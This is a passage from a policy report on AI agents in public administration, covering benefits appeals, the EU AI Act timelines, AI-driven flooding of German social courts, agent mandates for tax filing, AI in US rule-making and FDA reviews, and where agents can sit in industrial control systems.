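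Agencies have considerable latitude in interpreting the phrase "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without triggering the safeguards. The advice concerns hiring, but a benefits agency could apply the same reasoning to an agent that proposes suspending benefits. An official who approves a proposal after ten seconds has not done the review OPM describes, but the agency decides whether the review was good enough. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

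### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The high-risk category also includes AI used in safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and supplies of water, gas and electricity. The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The authority that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, tell those affected that it is being used, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Before first using a benefits system, the authority must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

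These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to AI used in benefits and critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, and to AI that forms part of a product with its own EU safety rules, such as a medical device, from 2 August 2028. Until then, claimants must rely on data protection law and their national rights of appeal.

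Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, if the decision relies on certain high-risk systems. It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The EU did not postpone Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply only from December 2027, so an authority could argue that the right does not yet cover any system. Article 86 also excludes critical infrastructure, so it would not help a household that lost its water supply because of an agent.

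Suppliers generally have no new duties for a type and model of system already on the market before the deadline until they significantly change its design. The original Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design had not changed. An agent may have to comply sooner, because agencies often replace the language model inside it, and a regulator could reasonably treat that as a significant change.

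The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation's introductory text excludes systems intended solely to improve performance or efficiency. An agent that moves pumping to cheaper hours at the pumping station described earlier would seem to fall outside the rules. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, and a pump schedule that left the town without water to fight a fire could do that. The plant's operator would be wise to consider what happens if the agent fails, whatever its supplier says it is for.

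### The record an appeal needs

The agency needs to save the evidence for a decision when the agent acts. An appeal body has to reconstruct that decision, possibly months later, after the databases have changed. Asking the model to explain the decision again is not enough, because its answer may differ or the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

| What the agency keeps | What an appeal body can check |
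|---|---|
| The data the agent received, with sources and dates | Whether the facts were right at the time |
| The legal rule and the agent's instructions that day | Whether the agency applied the right law |
| The model version, each tool the agent used and the result | What the agent did and who else the same fault may have affected |
| The calculation, line by line | Whether the amount follows from the facts |
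| What an official saw, changed and approved, with times | Whether a person considered the case |
| The notice and evidence of delivery | Whether the claimant could respond in time |
| A list of services that received the result | Where the agency must send a correction |

The notice should use the same evidence. If a Robodebt letter had listed the A$0 a claimant reported for each fortnight beside the A$1,000 the department calculated, it would have shown her exactly what to dispute. Ordinary software can fill in those figures from the record, and a language model can write the rest in plain language.

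US federal agencies do not have to keep everything an AI system produces. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Material is more likely to be a record if the agency relied on it for a decision, shared it or saved it in its own systems. Information that stays on a supplier's platform does not necessarily count as a record. The guidance also lets agencies destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next record in the process.

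The guidance lists only uses in which a person asks for an answer, summary, draft, transcript or revision, and none in which an agent acts alone. If an agency treated an agent's database queries as intermediary records, it might delete them as soon as the agent had written its letter, and the claimant would lose the best evidence of what went wrong. The guidance also requires agencies' records policies to protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by the agencies' actions, which is a strong reason to keep the queries at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

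The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a system like MiDAS, which reopened claims from six years earlier. An agency should keep its evidence for as long as it reserves the right to reclaim a payment. If it cannot show what its AI agent relied on, it should restore the payment rather than ask the claimant for old payslips.

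## Claims and requests filed by the public's own agents

An AI model can write an appeal in a minute, which removes one reason so few people challenge wrong decisions. It can just as easily write a benefit claim or a request for official documents. A benefits office or a court usually has to consider each of these, whereas a company that receives too many letters can raise its prices or drop its most demanding customers.

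### What agentic flooding means

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. It counts ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search. This is a broad use of "agent", since someone who pastes a chatbot's text into a form still does most of the steps herself.

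Flooding can be quantitative, in which a service gets more requests, or qualitative, in which each request is more complex. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters a week and spends ten minutes on each, or about 167 hours. The work doubles if the office receives twice as many letters or if each takes twice as long to read. If both happen, the office needs about 667 hours. A limit on how many letters each person may send would help with the number of letters but not with their length.

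Demand has risen before when governments made a service easier to use. Boston received 33% more reports after it introduced an app for requesting city services. An agent could save people more effort than an app does, because it can explain the rules, gather the documents and follow up on a late reply.

### Eighty-four cases

Schmitz and colleagues searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries. A language model with web search first listed 2,288 services that AI might affect. Other model calls then researched and criticised each case, and Schmitz made the final decision. Each included case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. Only 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three conditions. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them, and only outside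 sources did so in the other 26. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened.

In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text and generally handled the rest of the process by hand. Agents that work through government websites on their own are not yet evident, and one likely reason is that many cannot get in. *Please Build Social Services for AI Agents That Finish the Job* (Vota, 2026) describes RADAR, a test covering 20 services in 166 countries. In every country, AI models explained services better than agents could reach them. Agents may also go unnoticed, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a letter, but a short form looks the same whoever filled it in.

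The study cannot show that AI caused these surges. Schmitz and colleagues chose cases because someone had blamed AI, and they did not compare them with similar services where people used AI and demand stayed flat. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Officials with a backlog may also prefer to blame AI rather than a staff shortage. Still, officials in many countries have independently described the same kind of text, so AI has probably had some effect, though its size is unknown.

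### Urgent applications in German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. The courts rarely charge claimants fees and do not require them to have a lawyer. Someone who cannot wait for a full judgment can file an urgent application, and the court makes a provisional order if the claim is probably justified and the need is pressing.

Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) reports that urgent applications to the court rose 53%, from 705 in 2024 to 1,080 in 2025, while ordinary claims rose 10%, from 8,865 to 9,770. The surge in urgent applications began in the second half of the year, and many applicants had no lawyer. Judges received extremely long submissions, some citing court rulings that did not exist. The court thinks AI was a major reason for the increase.

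The court's longer record makes the surge look less dramatic. The court received fewer new cases in 2025 than in any year from 2016 to 2021. Urgent applications about the basic income benefit rose from 503 to 728, but there had been 1,273 in 2016, before chatbots could write them. The surge also had local causes, including a regional authority's new policy on funding assistants for children in nurseries, which led mostly to urgent cases. Ordinary claims finished about a month sooner on average than in 2024.

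Schmitz and colleagues report that caseloads at some German social courts rose by 55% in 2025. According to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement from the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, that 55% is the increase in urgent applications in North Rhine-Westphalia. Ordinary claims there rose by only 9%, to 66,308. The state's social courts had received 89,384 claims in 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

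Growth has been faster in 2026. From January to July, urgent proceedings against jobcentres, which pay basic income, rose by 125% compared with the same months of 2025 (Sell, *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, 2026). In August the president of the Federal Social Court warned that such cases could paralyse the courts (Rath, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, 2026). But the courts do not keep statistics on AI-written submissions (Walsroder Zeitung, *Sozialgerichte*, 2026), so nobody can say how much of the increase comes from AI.

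### Information requests and American lawsuits

The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues class this case as purely quantitative. The government's explanation deserves some caution, because a government that wants fewer requests has an interest in describing them as AI-generated. *The Guardian*, which Schmitz and colleagues cite for the case, reported that opposition and crossbench politicians attacked the changes as undemocratic.

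*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) describes a study of 4.5 million civil cases filed in American federal courts since 2005. People without a lawyer brought 11% of cases in 2022 and 16.8% in 2025. The share could also have risen because lawyers filed fewer cases, but the timing fits the spread of chatbots, and Schmitz and colleagues report that self-represented cases have also become much longer.

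### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues propose a 13-factor risk matrix that a government can use to compare its services. Five factors concern the likelihood of flooding, which rises when capable agents are cheap, when software can easily use the service's website, when applying used to take a lot of effort, and when a successful request is worth a lot. The other eight concern severity, such as how much extra work the service can absorb, what the law requires it to do with each request, and whether its budget relies on many eligible people never applying.

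A German social court scores badly on most of these factors. It accepts text of any length, a successful claim may pay someone's rent, and judges must examine every submission carefully. A parking permit office is much safer, because its form is short and each car needs only one permit. Tax returns fall in between. Each person can file only one a year, but people who never bothered to file may start, and agents may help others claim more deductions.

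The matrix draws on theory, earlier surges and the new cases. Schmitz and colleagues did not place their 84 cases in it or test whether it predicts flooding, so it is better used as a checklist than a forecast.

### Less demand or more capacity

A government can respond by discouraging requests or by adding capacity to handle them. The measures in the first two rows of the table discourage requests, and those in the last two add capacity.

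| Response | Examples | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Fees, in-person appointments, limits per person | Quick to introduce | Deters people with good claims |
| Reduce the reward | Lower payments, fines for failed applications | Still works as agents improve | Usually needs legislation and hurts eligible people |
| Redesign the service | Structured forms, digital identity, payments without an application | Can improve the service for everyone | Can take years |
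| Process requests with AI | Sorting, drafting, deciding routine cases | Can handle large volumes | Legal limits on automation, dependence on suppliers |

Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Some of the AI tools analyse responses to public consultations. Schmitz and colleagues think the governments' responses so far appear effective, but they did not measure the results.

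Fees are a tempting response to a surge in filings because they need little more than a payment system and a rule. In November 2026 Germany's state justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", according to taz. Schebitz (2026) reports in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* that the ministers are examining whether applicants should contribute to the cost. Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee for claims after courts received submissions of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

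Suppose a court charges €30 for an urgent application. A jobcentre has wrongly stopped one woman's payments, and she has €12 left. Another applicant has savings and files ten hopeless applications that a chatbot wrote. The fee shuts out the woman and costs the other applicant €300. A refund for successful applicants would not help her, because she needs the money before the court decides. The court could exempt poor people, but almost everyone who claims basic income is poor, so it would have to exempt nearly all claimants or make them prove their poverty on another form.

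In-person checks have a similar effect. Social courts hear disputes over wheelchairs, and a claimant without a suitable one may be unable to attend. If only AI-written applications carried a fee, the court would have to identify them, and applicants would have good reason to hide their use of AI. The fee would also penalise people who use AI because they speak little German or cannot find a lawyer, the two reasons the Duisburg court gives.

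Narrower measures would do less damage. A limit on applications per verified person would stop the ten hopeless ones and let the woman file hers. A form with fields for the decision she disputes and the date her money will run out would spare the judge a 300-page submission. The judges' association recommends digital access with assistance, and the assistance could also correct bad advice. Its members have seen chatbots tell people to file an urgent application before asking the jobcentre for the benefit, and people who do this may lose even if they are entitled to the money.

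### Claims that paperwork used to deter

Some of the extra demand may come from people who were always entitled to help. Sell reports that people filed about half a million objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025. Between a quarter and a third of completed objections succeeded at least partly, as did a third of the lawsuits. Jobcentre errors or omissions decided 51% of the successful objections. If those shares applied to all the objections, jobcentres would have corrected between 125,000 and 167,000 decisions, at least 60,000 of them because of their own mistakes.

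The expert report that Sell discusses gives growing financial pressure on people with low incomes as a possible reason for the surge in urgent cases. Lawyers are also scarce, so a chatbot may be the only legal help some claimants can get. A parliamentary question published by the Bundestag (2026) reports 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law.

The 2025 success rates combine AI-written cases with all the others, so they don't show how AI-written cases fare. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves German claimants' chances. But a lower success rate would not prove that the additional claims were worthless. If a court hears 1,000 claims and a third succeed, about 333 people get a correction. If it hears 2,000 and a quarter succeed, the judges have twice as much work, but 500 people get a correction, so about 167 more receive what they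 are legally owed.

Most of the 84 cases involve ordinary users acting honestly, though some involve bad faith. In Brazil, for example, applicants used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefit. When more honest people apply than a government has budgeted for, it must find more money, cut the benefit or make applying difficult again. Parliament should make that choice openly, rather than leave it to an office that adds a fee to clear its backlog.

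### Proof that an agent speaks for a citizen

Agents may soon submit claims as well as write them. In Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026), Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, says he expects people eventually to ask a personal agent to complete their tax return by dealing with the government's own agents. Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, which pays benefits, expects people to use agents to find services. Both said in September 2026 that their organisations were a long way from accepting such agents. Thorpe said they lacked "the plumbing necessary for agentic identity", particularly for citizens.

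Giving the agent the citizen's own password is the easiest method and also the worst. As when an agent uses a caseworker's account, no one can tell from the log who acted. The agent could also change the bank account that receives the citizen's refund.

Vota proposes a mandate instead. The citizen logs in once with her national digital identity and gives the agent a limited permission that she can withdraw. The permission might let one named agent prepare and file this year's tax return until 31 October, but not change her bank details. The agent would have its own credential, like the benefits office's agent, so the tax office could check each request against the mandate and record which agent filed the return. The same system would let the office limit requests per person, however many agents that person used.

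Mastercard already uses a similar design for purchases, with a separate token for each agent and a record of the customer's consent, though Vota describes its projects as pilots with a handful of transactions. A bank can choose which customers to offer such a service, but a tax office must also serve people who lack or distrust digital identity and people who need a relative or guardian to act for them. It would therefore have to keep other ways to file and to appoint a representative.

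A valid mandate proves only that the citizen gave permission. A controlling partner may have pressured her into giving it, and an agent with permission to file her tax return can still make errors in it.

### Who answers for a false declaration

Suppose the agent deducts A$900 for work tools that the taxpayer never bought. The agent cannot pay a penalty, so responsibility must fall on the taxpayer, the company that supplied the agent, or the tax office if its own data or software caused the mistake. Thorpe asked what the government's responsibility is when someone sets up an agent without suitable limits, but the officials offered no answer.

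Australian law on human tax advisers offers a partial model. A taxpayer who gives a registered tax agent all the relevant information is generally protected from penalties for the agent's carelessness, although she still owes the tax. An AI model cannot register as a tax agent, but the company that supplies it might be able to, and the government could make registration a condition of filing for other people. Someone who built her own AI agent would have no supplier to share the responsibility.

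Before accepting the return, the tax office could also show the taxpayer a short statement listing each figure and its source. She would see A$900 for tools, marked as the agent's entry, and could remove it. The office would keep the statement she approved, because the agent's own log may belong to a supplier abroad. Citizens can approve things as carelessly as officials do, so her approval would be weak evidence that she had noticed the error. The office could correct the tax on the basis of her approval, but it should not penalise her for dishonesty without evidence that she knew the figure was false.

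## Agents in rule-making, licensing and inspection

A mistake in a regulation binds everyone the regulation covers, while an invented deduction in a tax return affects one taxpayer. A company can rewrite a bad internal policy overnight, but a US federal agency usually has to go through a public procedure to change a rule, and people must obey the faulty version until the procedure ends.

### Where AI enters the making of a rule

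Federal agencies make most of their rules by "notice and comment". An agency chooses a rule to write, change or repeal and publishes a proposal that anyone may comment on. It then publishes the final rule with a preamble that gives its reasons and answers the main comments.

AI can now take part in all of these stages. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury Department has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. The public can now write comments with AI, and agencies use it to read them. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral, and that the Department of Transportation (DOT) uses agentic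 AI to sort comments by topic and sentiment. Language models can also draft the replies to comments and the rest of the preamble. Officials still approve every rule, so these systems are at the drafting and recommending levels of the ladder of autonomy.

### The Department of Transportation's 20-minute drafts

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the U.S. Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. "We want good enough," the general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, according to meeting notes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini's part taking no more than 20 minutes.

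By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. The only known error occurred in the demonstration, when Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but apparently lacked the text that would become law. The presenter had given it only a few keywords, so the failure is weak evidence of what an experienced rule writer could do with the same tool.

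The plan's supporters argued that it would save time and that staff would catch any errors. DOT did not respond to ProPublica. A later AI policy from the Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final document. It does not specify how thorough the review must be.

### A tool for choosing rules to repeal

In 2025 DOGE, the cost-cutting body whose staff had gained access to several agencies' records, built an AI tool to find regulations that the law no longer required. DOGE estimated in a presentation that about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal regulations could be eliminated, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. In the same presentation, DOGE said the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing rules in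 under two weeks.

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes what is apparently the same tool, SweetREX, at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). SweetREX recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would then review the recommendations, and HUD staff would make the final decision. But under the instructions, deletion was "the default case", and only employees who disagreed with it were asked to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet.

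DOGE defended SweetREX by saying that staff stayed in control at every step and that lawyers would gain time for more valuable work. It estimated that the tool could analyse more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, compared with 36 hours for people. At the 36-hour rate, one person would have 1.3 seconds per comment, and ten people sharing the work would have 13 seconds. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this review often took weeks. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) describes another set of records, which list the tool's time as under half an hour. It is unclear whether HUD changed any rule because of SweetREX, so nobody outside the government can check the tool's recommendations against the results.

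### The State Farm standard

The leading case on such decisions, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerns a repeal by DOT itself. In 1981 its highway safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency saw little safety benefit in the requirement because it expected carmakers to choose belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held the repeal unlawful because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone and had dismissed the belts too quickly.

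Under *State Farm*, a court can strike down a rule if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, or ignored an important aspect of the problem. It can also do so if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement. The same test applies to repeals. Jacobin reports that SweetREX looked for rules that imposed costs on private companies, among other criteria. An agency that repealed a safety rule for that reason alone, without considering the injuries the rule prevented, would probably lose in court.

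Agencies must also respond to significant comments, meaning those that raise a point that could change the rule, even if only one person raises it.

Using AI does not break these requirements by itself, but Jones and Ünel warn in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies may become more efficient but less transparent. Courts mostly judge the reasons an agency publishes and seldom investigate how officials arrived at them, so a language model can write a persuasive preamble for a decision that nobody reasoned through. In 2019, however, the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. Challengers could use that precedent against an agency that chose which rules to repeal and then had a model supply the reasons, but they would need evidence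 that the decision came first.

### What counts as considering 100,000 comments

The law has never required agency heads to read every comment. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse evidence, as long as the official who decides then considers it. An AI agent's summary could therefore be lawful if it gives the official what she needs to decide.

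An agent that sorts public comments into support and opposition can hide the ones that matter most, because rule-making is not a vote. Suppose DOT proposes to allow a cheaper valve on railway tank cars and receives 100,000 comments. Nearly all of them argue about cost, but one metallurgist explains that the valve's steel turns brittle at −30°C. The agent files her comment under "safety concerns, opposed", so DOT writes in the preamble that it takes safety seriously and never addresses the brittle steel.

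If someone sues, her comment is still in the public file, and the challenger only has to point to it. DOT would have no answer in the preamble and could not normally supply one in court. Something similar happened in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had planned limits on air pollution that drifts between states, and commenters asked whether its reasoning would hold if some states dropped out. The Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four because the agency had probably not given an adequate answer. The dissenters doubted that the comments had raised the point clearly enough, which suggests that a summary could easily lose such a point. If nobody sues over the valve, the rule takes effect, and a problem with the steel might not be discovered until the first cold winter.

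Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this risk, because a tool could miss the most important response and still agree with officials about nearly everything else. In 2025 the British government reported that its tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with results almost identical to those of officials. That is good evidence that the tool finds common themes, but it doesn't show that the tool would catch a single important response.

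Random checks do not solve the problem either. If DOT's staff read 1,000 of the 100,000 comments, they have a 1% chance of seeing the metallurgist's. It would be better to use software to group identical form letters and have people read the rest. If 97,000 of the comments were copies, reading the other 3,000 at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or two and a half weeks for five people. The agent could still suggest a reading order, with technical and unusual comments first.

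The agency also needs to keep the agent's instructions and summaries. DOT's policy is to delete AI prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first copy anything that counts as an official record into a separate system. Comment periods often last 30 or 60 days, and lawsuits come later. DOT would need the instructions and summaries even if a court never asked for them, because without them it could not find out why the agent had dropped an objection or which other rules had the same problem.

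### Product approvals and inspections

A new medicine goes through comparable stages. The company submits its trial results, reviewers study them and ask questions, the regulator decides, and inspectors visit the factories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has brought AI into much of this work. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, a language-model assistant. That December it gave all employees optional agent tools for tasks such as reviewing products before sale, validating reviews and preparing inspections. More than 70% of staff were already using Elsa by then. In May 2026 the FDA added custom agents and began to connect Elsa to a platform that combines more than 40 data systems.

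In July 2025 three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One warned, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The agency's AI chief, Jeremy Walsh, said Elsa was no different in this respect from many other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. The FDA has since upgraded Elsa and changed the underlying model, so these accounts may be out of date, but it gave no error rates when it announced the agent tools and the latest version.

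The FDA's main defence, as it stated in May 2026, is that human experts verify all inputs, analysis and outputs. This is hard to reconcile with the time savings the agency reports. Wagner writes in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* that, according to the FDA, some tasks that took two or three days now take six minutes. A reviewer who traced every statement back to the company's data would still save some time, but much less than that.

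FDA officials say that AI makes no regulatory decisions today but would not rule it out later, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. But AI already influences decisions. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) describes a pilot that uses it to pick out low-risk factories for one-day inspections. The FDA had carried out 46 of these inspections by the end of April 2026, according to Medmarc's *FDA Unveils Upgrades for the Agency’s Elsa AI Agent*. If the software wrongly rates a factory as low-risk, inspectors have less time to discover the mistake. Turow also reports that officials publicly denied using AI for enforcement letters, then acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about advertising.

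Regulators elsewhere are also adopting AI. The European Medicines Agency has an initiative called Regulus, and Ukraine's ePermit makes preliminary checks of permit documents. Using AI for preliminary checks is safer than using it to write summaries for the official who decides, because an applicant can correct the record if the software wrongly flags a document, and an official who reads the file can still find a problem the software missed. The risk grows once officials read only the files that the software flags.

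### Faster reviews and weaker reviewers

AI could make drug reviews much faster. Turow reports that FDA staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, earlier decisions and company submissions. If AI halved that work, a reviewer would have roughly a quarter of her week freed to judge the evidence, and patients might get useful medicines sooner.

The case for consistency is weaker. Wagner suggests that AI could apply the same standards to thousands of submissions and reduce differences between reviewers. But at the conference Turow describes, Steven Musser, a senior FDA food scientist, said the tools' outputs can vary from one query to the next. Consistency is also harmful when the shared standard is wrong, as it was in Robodebt. An agent that overlooked one kind of statistical error would overlook it in every company's application.

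Companies have started to write submissions with the review software in mind. Wagner advises them to make submissions "AI-ready" with uniform terms, clear cross-references and conclusions that can be traced to the data, which also helps human readers. Turow recommends that companies run their own AI over a submission before filing it, to find what the FDA's tool is likely to flag. Honest companies would use the results to fix gaps in their evidence, but others might only reword weak passages until their AI no longer flags them, which would not make the drug any safer.

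According to Musser, an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, without considering which studies were better. Such a company could exploit this by sponsoring many weak studies instead of a few good ones. A regulator can make this harder by having reviewers examine the original data and by keeping some of its test questions secret.

These safeguards depend on reviewers who know enough to disagree with an agent, and both agencies have lost experienced people. DOT had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees by January 2026, including more than 100 lawyers. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the FDA had over 1,000 openings in November. The FDA's commissioner and AI chief have also left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, July 2026) quotes a specialist who found it unclear who now governs AI across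 the agency.

AI may make these losses harder to repair, although it did not cause them. New reviewers learn to recognise a weak trial partly by doing the slow reading that Elsa now does for them. An agency could preserve that skill by having reviewers assess a random tenth of applications before they see the agent's analysis. Comparing the two assessments would reveal the agent's mistakes and show whether reviewers still find problems that the agent misses.

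## Where an agent can sit in an industrial control system

An agent that summarises a drug application affects patients only after officials act on its summary. At a water treatment plant, an agent could change a chemical dose within seconds, and households would drink the water because they cannot switch suppliers. The harm the agent could do depends largely on which parts of the control system it can reach.

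### From the river to the office

The Purdue model divides an industrial site's computers and devices into levels, from the equipment that touches the physical process (level 0) to the business offices (levels 4 and 5). A hypothetical water works illustrates what each level does. A storm has washed mud into the river that supplies the works. The works removes the mud with a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump and sink, then adds chlorine to kill germs.

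At level 0, a sensor measures how cloudy the incoming water is, and a pump injects the coagulant. A controller at level 1 reads the sensor and speeds up the pump, following a formula engineers programmed years ago. At level 2, an operator watches the readings on a supervisory screen and raises the target dose if the water stays cloudy. At level 3, which covers the whole site, engineers use the historian, a database of past readings, to decide which filters to clean tonight and which pump to service next month. In the offices at levels 4 and 5, staff order more coagulant and answer complaints about the taste.

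The table shows what an agent could do with access to each level. The times in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | What an agent could read | What an agent could change | Time for a person to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: sensors, pumps, valves | Single measurements | The position of a valve | Almost none |
| 1: local controllers | Readings and the control program | Pump speeds, or the program itself | Seconds |
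| 2: supervisory screens | Trends and alarms | Set points and alarm limits | Minutes |
| 3: site-wide systems | Years of readings, maintenance records | Cleaning and repair schedules | Hours |
| 4 and 5: offices | Exported data, invoices, emails | Orders, work requests, reports | Days |

An agent can do harm at level 2 without moving any equipment. If it raised an alarm limit to silence a nuisance alarm, the pumps would run as before, but the operator would lose a warning.

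NIST advises sites to set their firewalls so that only neighbouring levels can communicate. This stops an agent on the office network from sending commands straight to a pump controller. The agent could still affect the pumps if software at level 3 accepted its cleaning schedule and passed it down without anyone checking it.

### Why predictive models sit lower than language models

CISA and its partners observe in their December 2025 guidance that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the plant has exported.

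South Korea's state water company, K-water, uses predictive models near the treatment process. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes a system that controls all eight stages of treatment and recalculates every one to five minutes. To choose a coagulant dose, the software first classifies the incoming water as one of ten types, such as water after heavy rain or water full of algae. A model for that type, trained on one to three years of operating data, then predicts the dose. Each output is a number that engineers can compare with past practice.

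K-water's models act without waiting for approval, but they are not agents in the sense used here because they don't plan steps or choose tools. Shin puts the savings at nearly US$7 million a year, but gives no figure for wrong doses or for how often operators overrode the models. Shin also reports a 4% cut in chemical use from the first trial, at the Hwaseong plant, while Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* gives 19%, perhaps for a later and larger version.

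Language models are a worse fit for the lower levels. Du and Chan (2026) point out in their research survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, that the models cannot answer within the fraction of a millisecond that the fastest control loops allow, and that they may give different answers to the same question. Most processes at a water works are much slower, so inconsistency matters more there than delay.

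Du and Chan propose letting the language model adjust targets every few seconds or minutes while an ordinary controller, whose behaviour engineers can prove, runs the process. They treat the model's defects like those of a bad network connection. A slow answer is a delay, and a failed request is a lost message, after which the controller keeps its last target. A false answer is a disturbance, like a gust of wind on an aircraft. In the simplest case, an error of size *δ* in the target changes the command to the equipment by at most *L* × *δ*, where *L* measures how strongly the controller reacts to its target. If *δ* has a known limit and the controller can withstand disturbances of the resulting size, the process stays within a predictable range.

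Du and Chan offer this as a template for designers and find that formal proofs for real systems are mostly missing. The assumption that the model's errors have a limit is doubtful, because nothing inside a language model guarantees one. However, ordinary software can impose a limit by rejecting any target outside a fixed range.

A fixed range is not enough when the safety of a command depends on what the equipment is doing. Opening an inlet valve is safe when a tank is half full and dangerous when it is 96% full. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 15 commands of this kind. Each command appeared twice, once with the equipment in a safe state and once in an unsafe one, and a model scored only if it judged both correctly. No model could reliably tell the two cases apart without the equipment's readings. When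 given the readings, the best model got 13 of the 15 pairs right and the worst got none.

Larger models would probably do better with the readings. Without the readings, even a perfect model would fail, because it would receive identical text in both cases. An agent in the office may receive only a copy of the tank level that is several minutes old, so the final check on its command belongs at level 1, where the reading is current. The check does not need AI. In the same test, a plain program that applied the safety rules got all 15 pairs right, although Taukoor and colleagues had used those rules to define the correct answers.

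Some researchers are moving language models closer to the process. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) places one between the ordinary controllers of a simulated chemical plant and its safety system. The model can change set points within limits, switch on protective functions that engineers built earlier, run an approved procedure, shut the plant down in an orderly way or do nothing. It cannot command a valve. Software checks each proposal against fixed limits and first tests the riskier kinds in a simulation. A Korean research institute takes a similar precaution with predictive models. Its system predicts coagulant doses every hour and tests them in a virtual water works before using them in the real one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*.

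### The December 2025 principles

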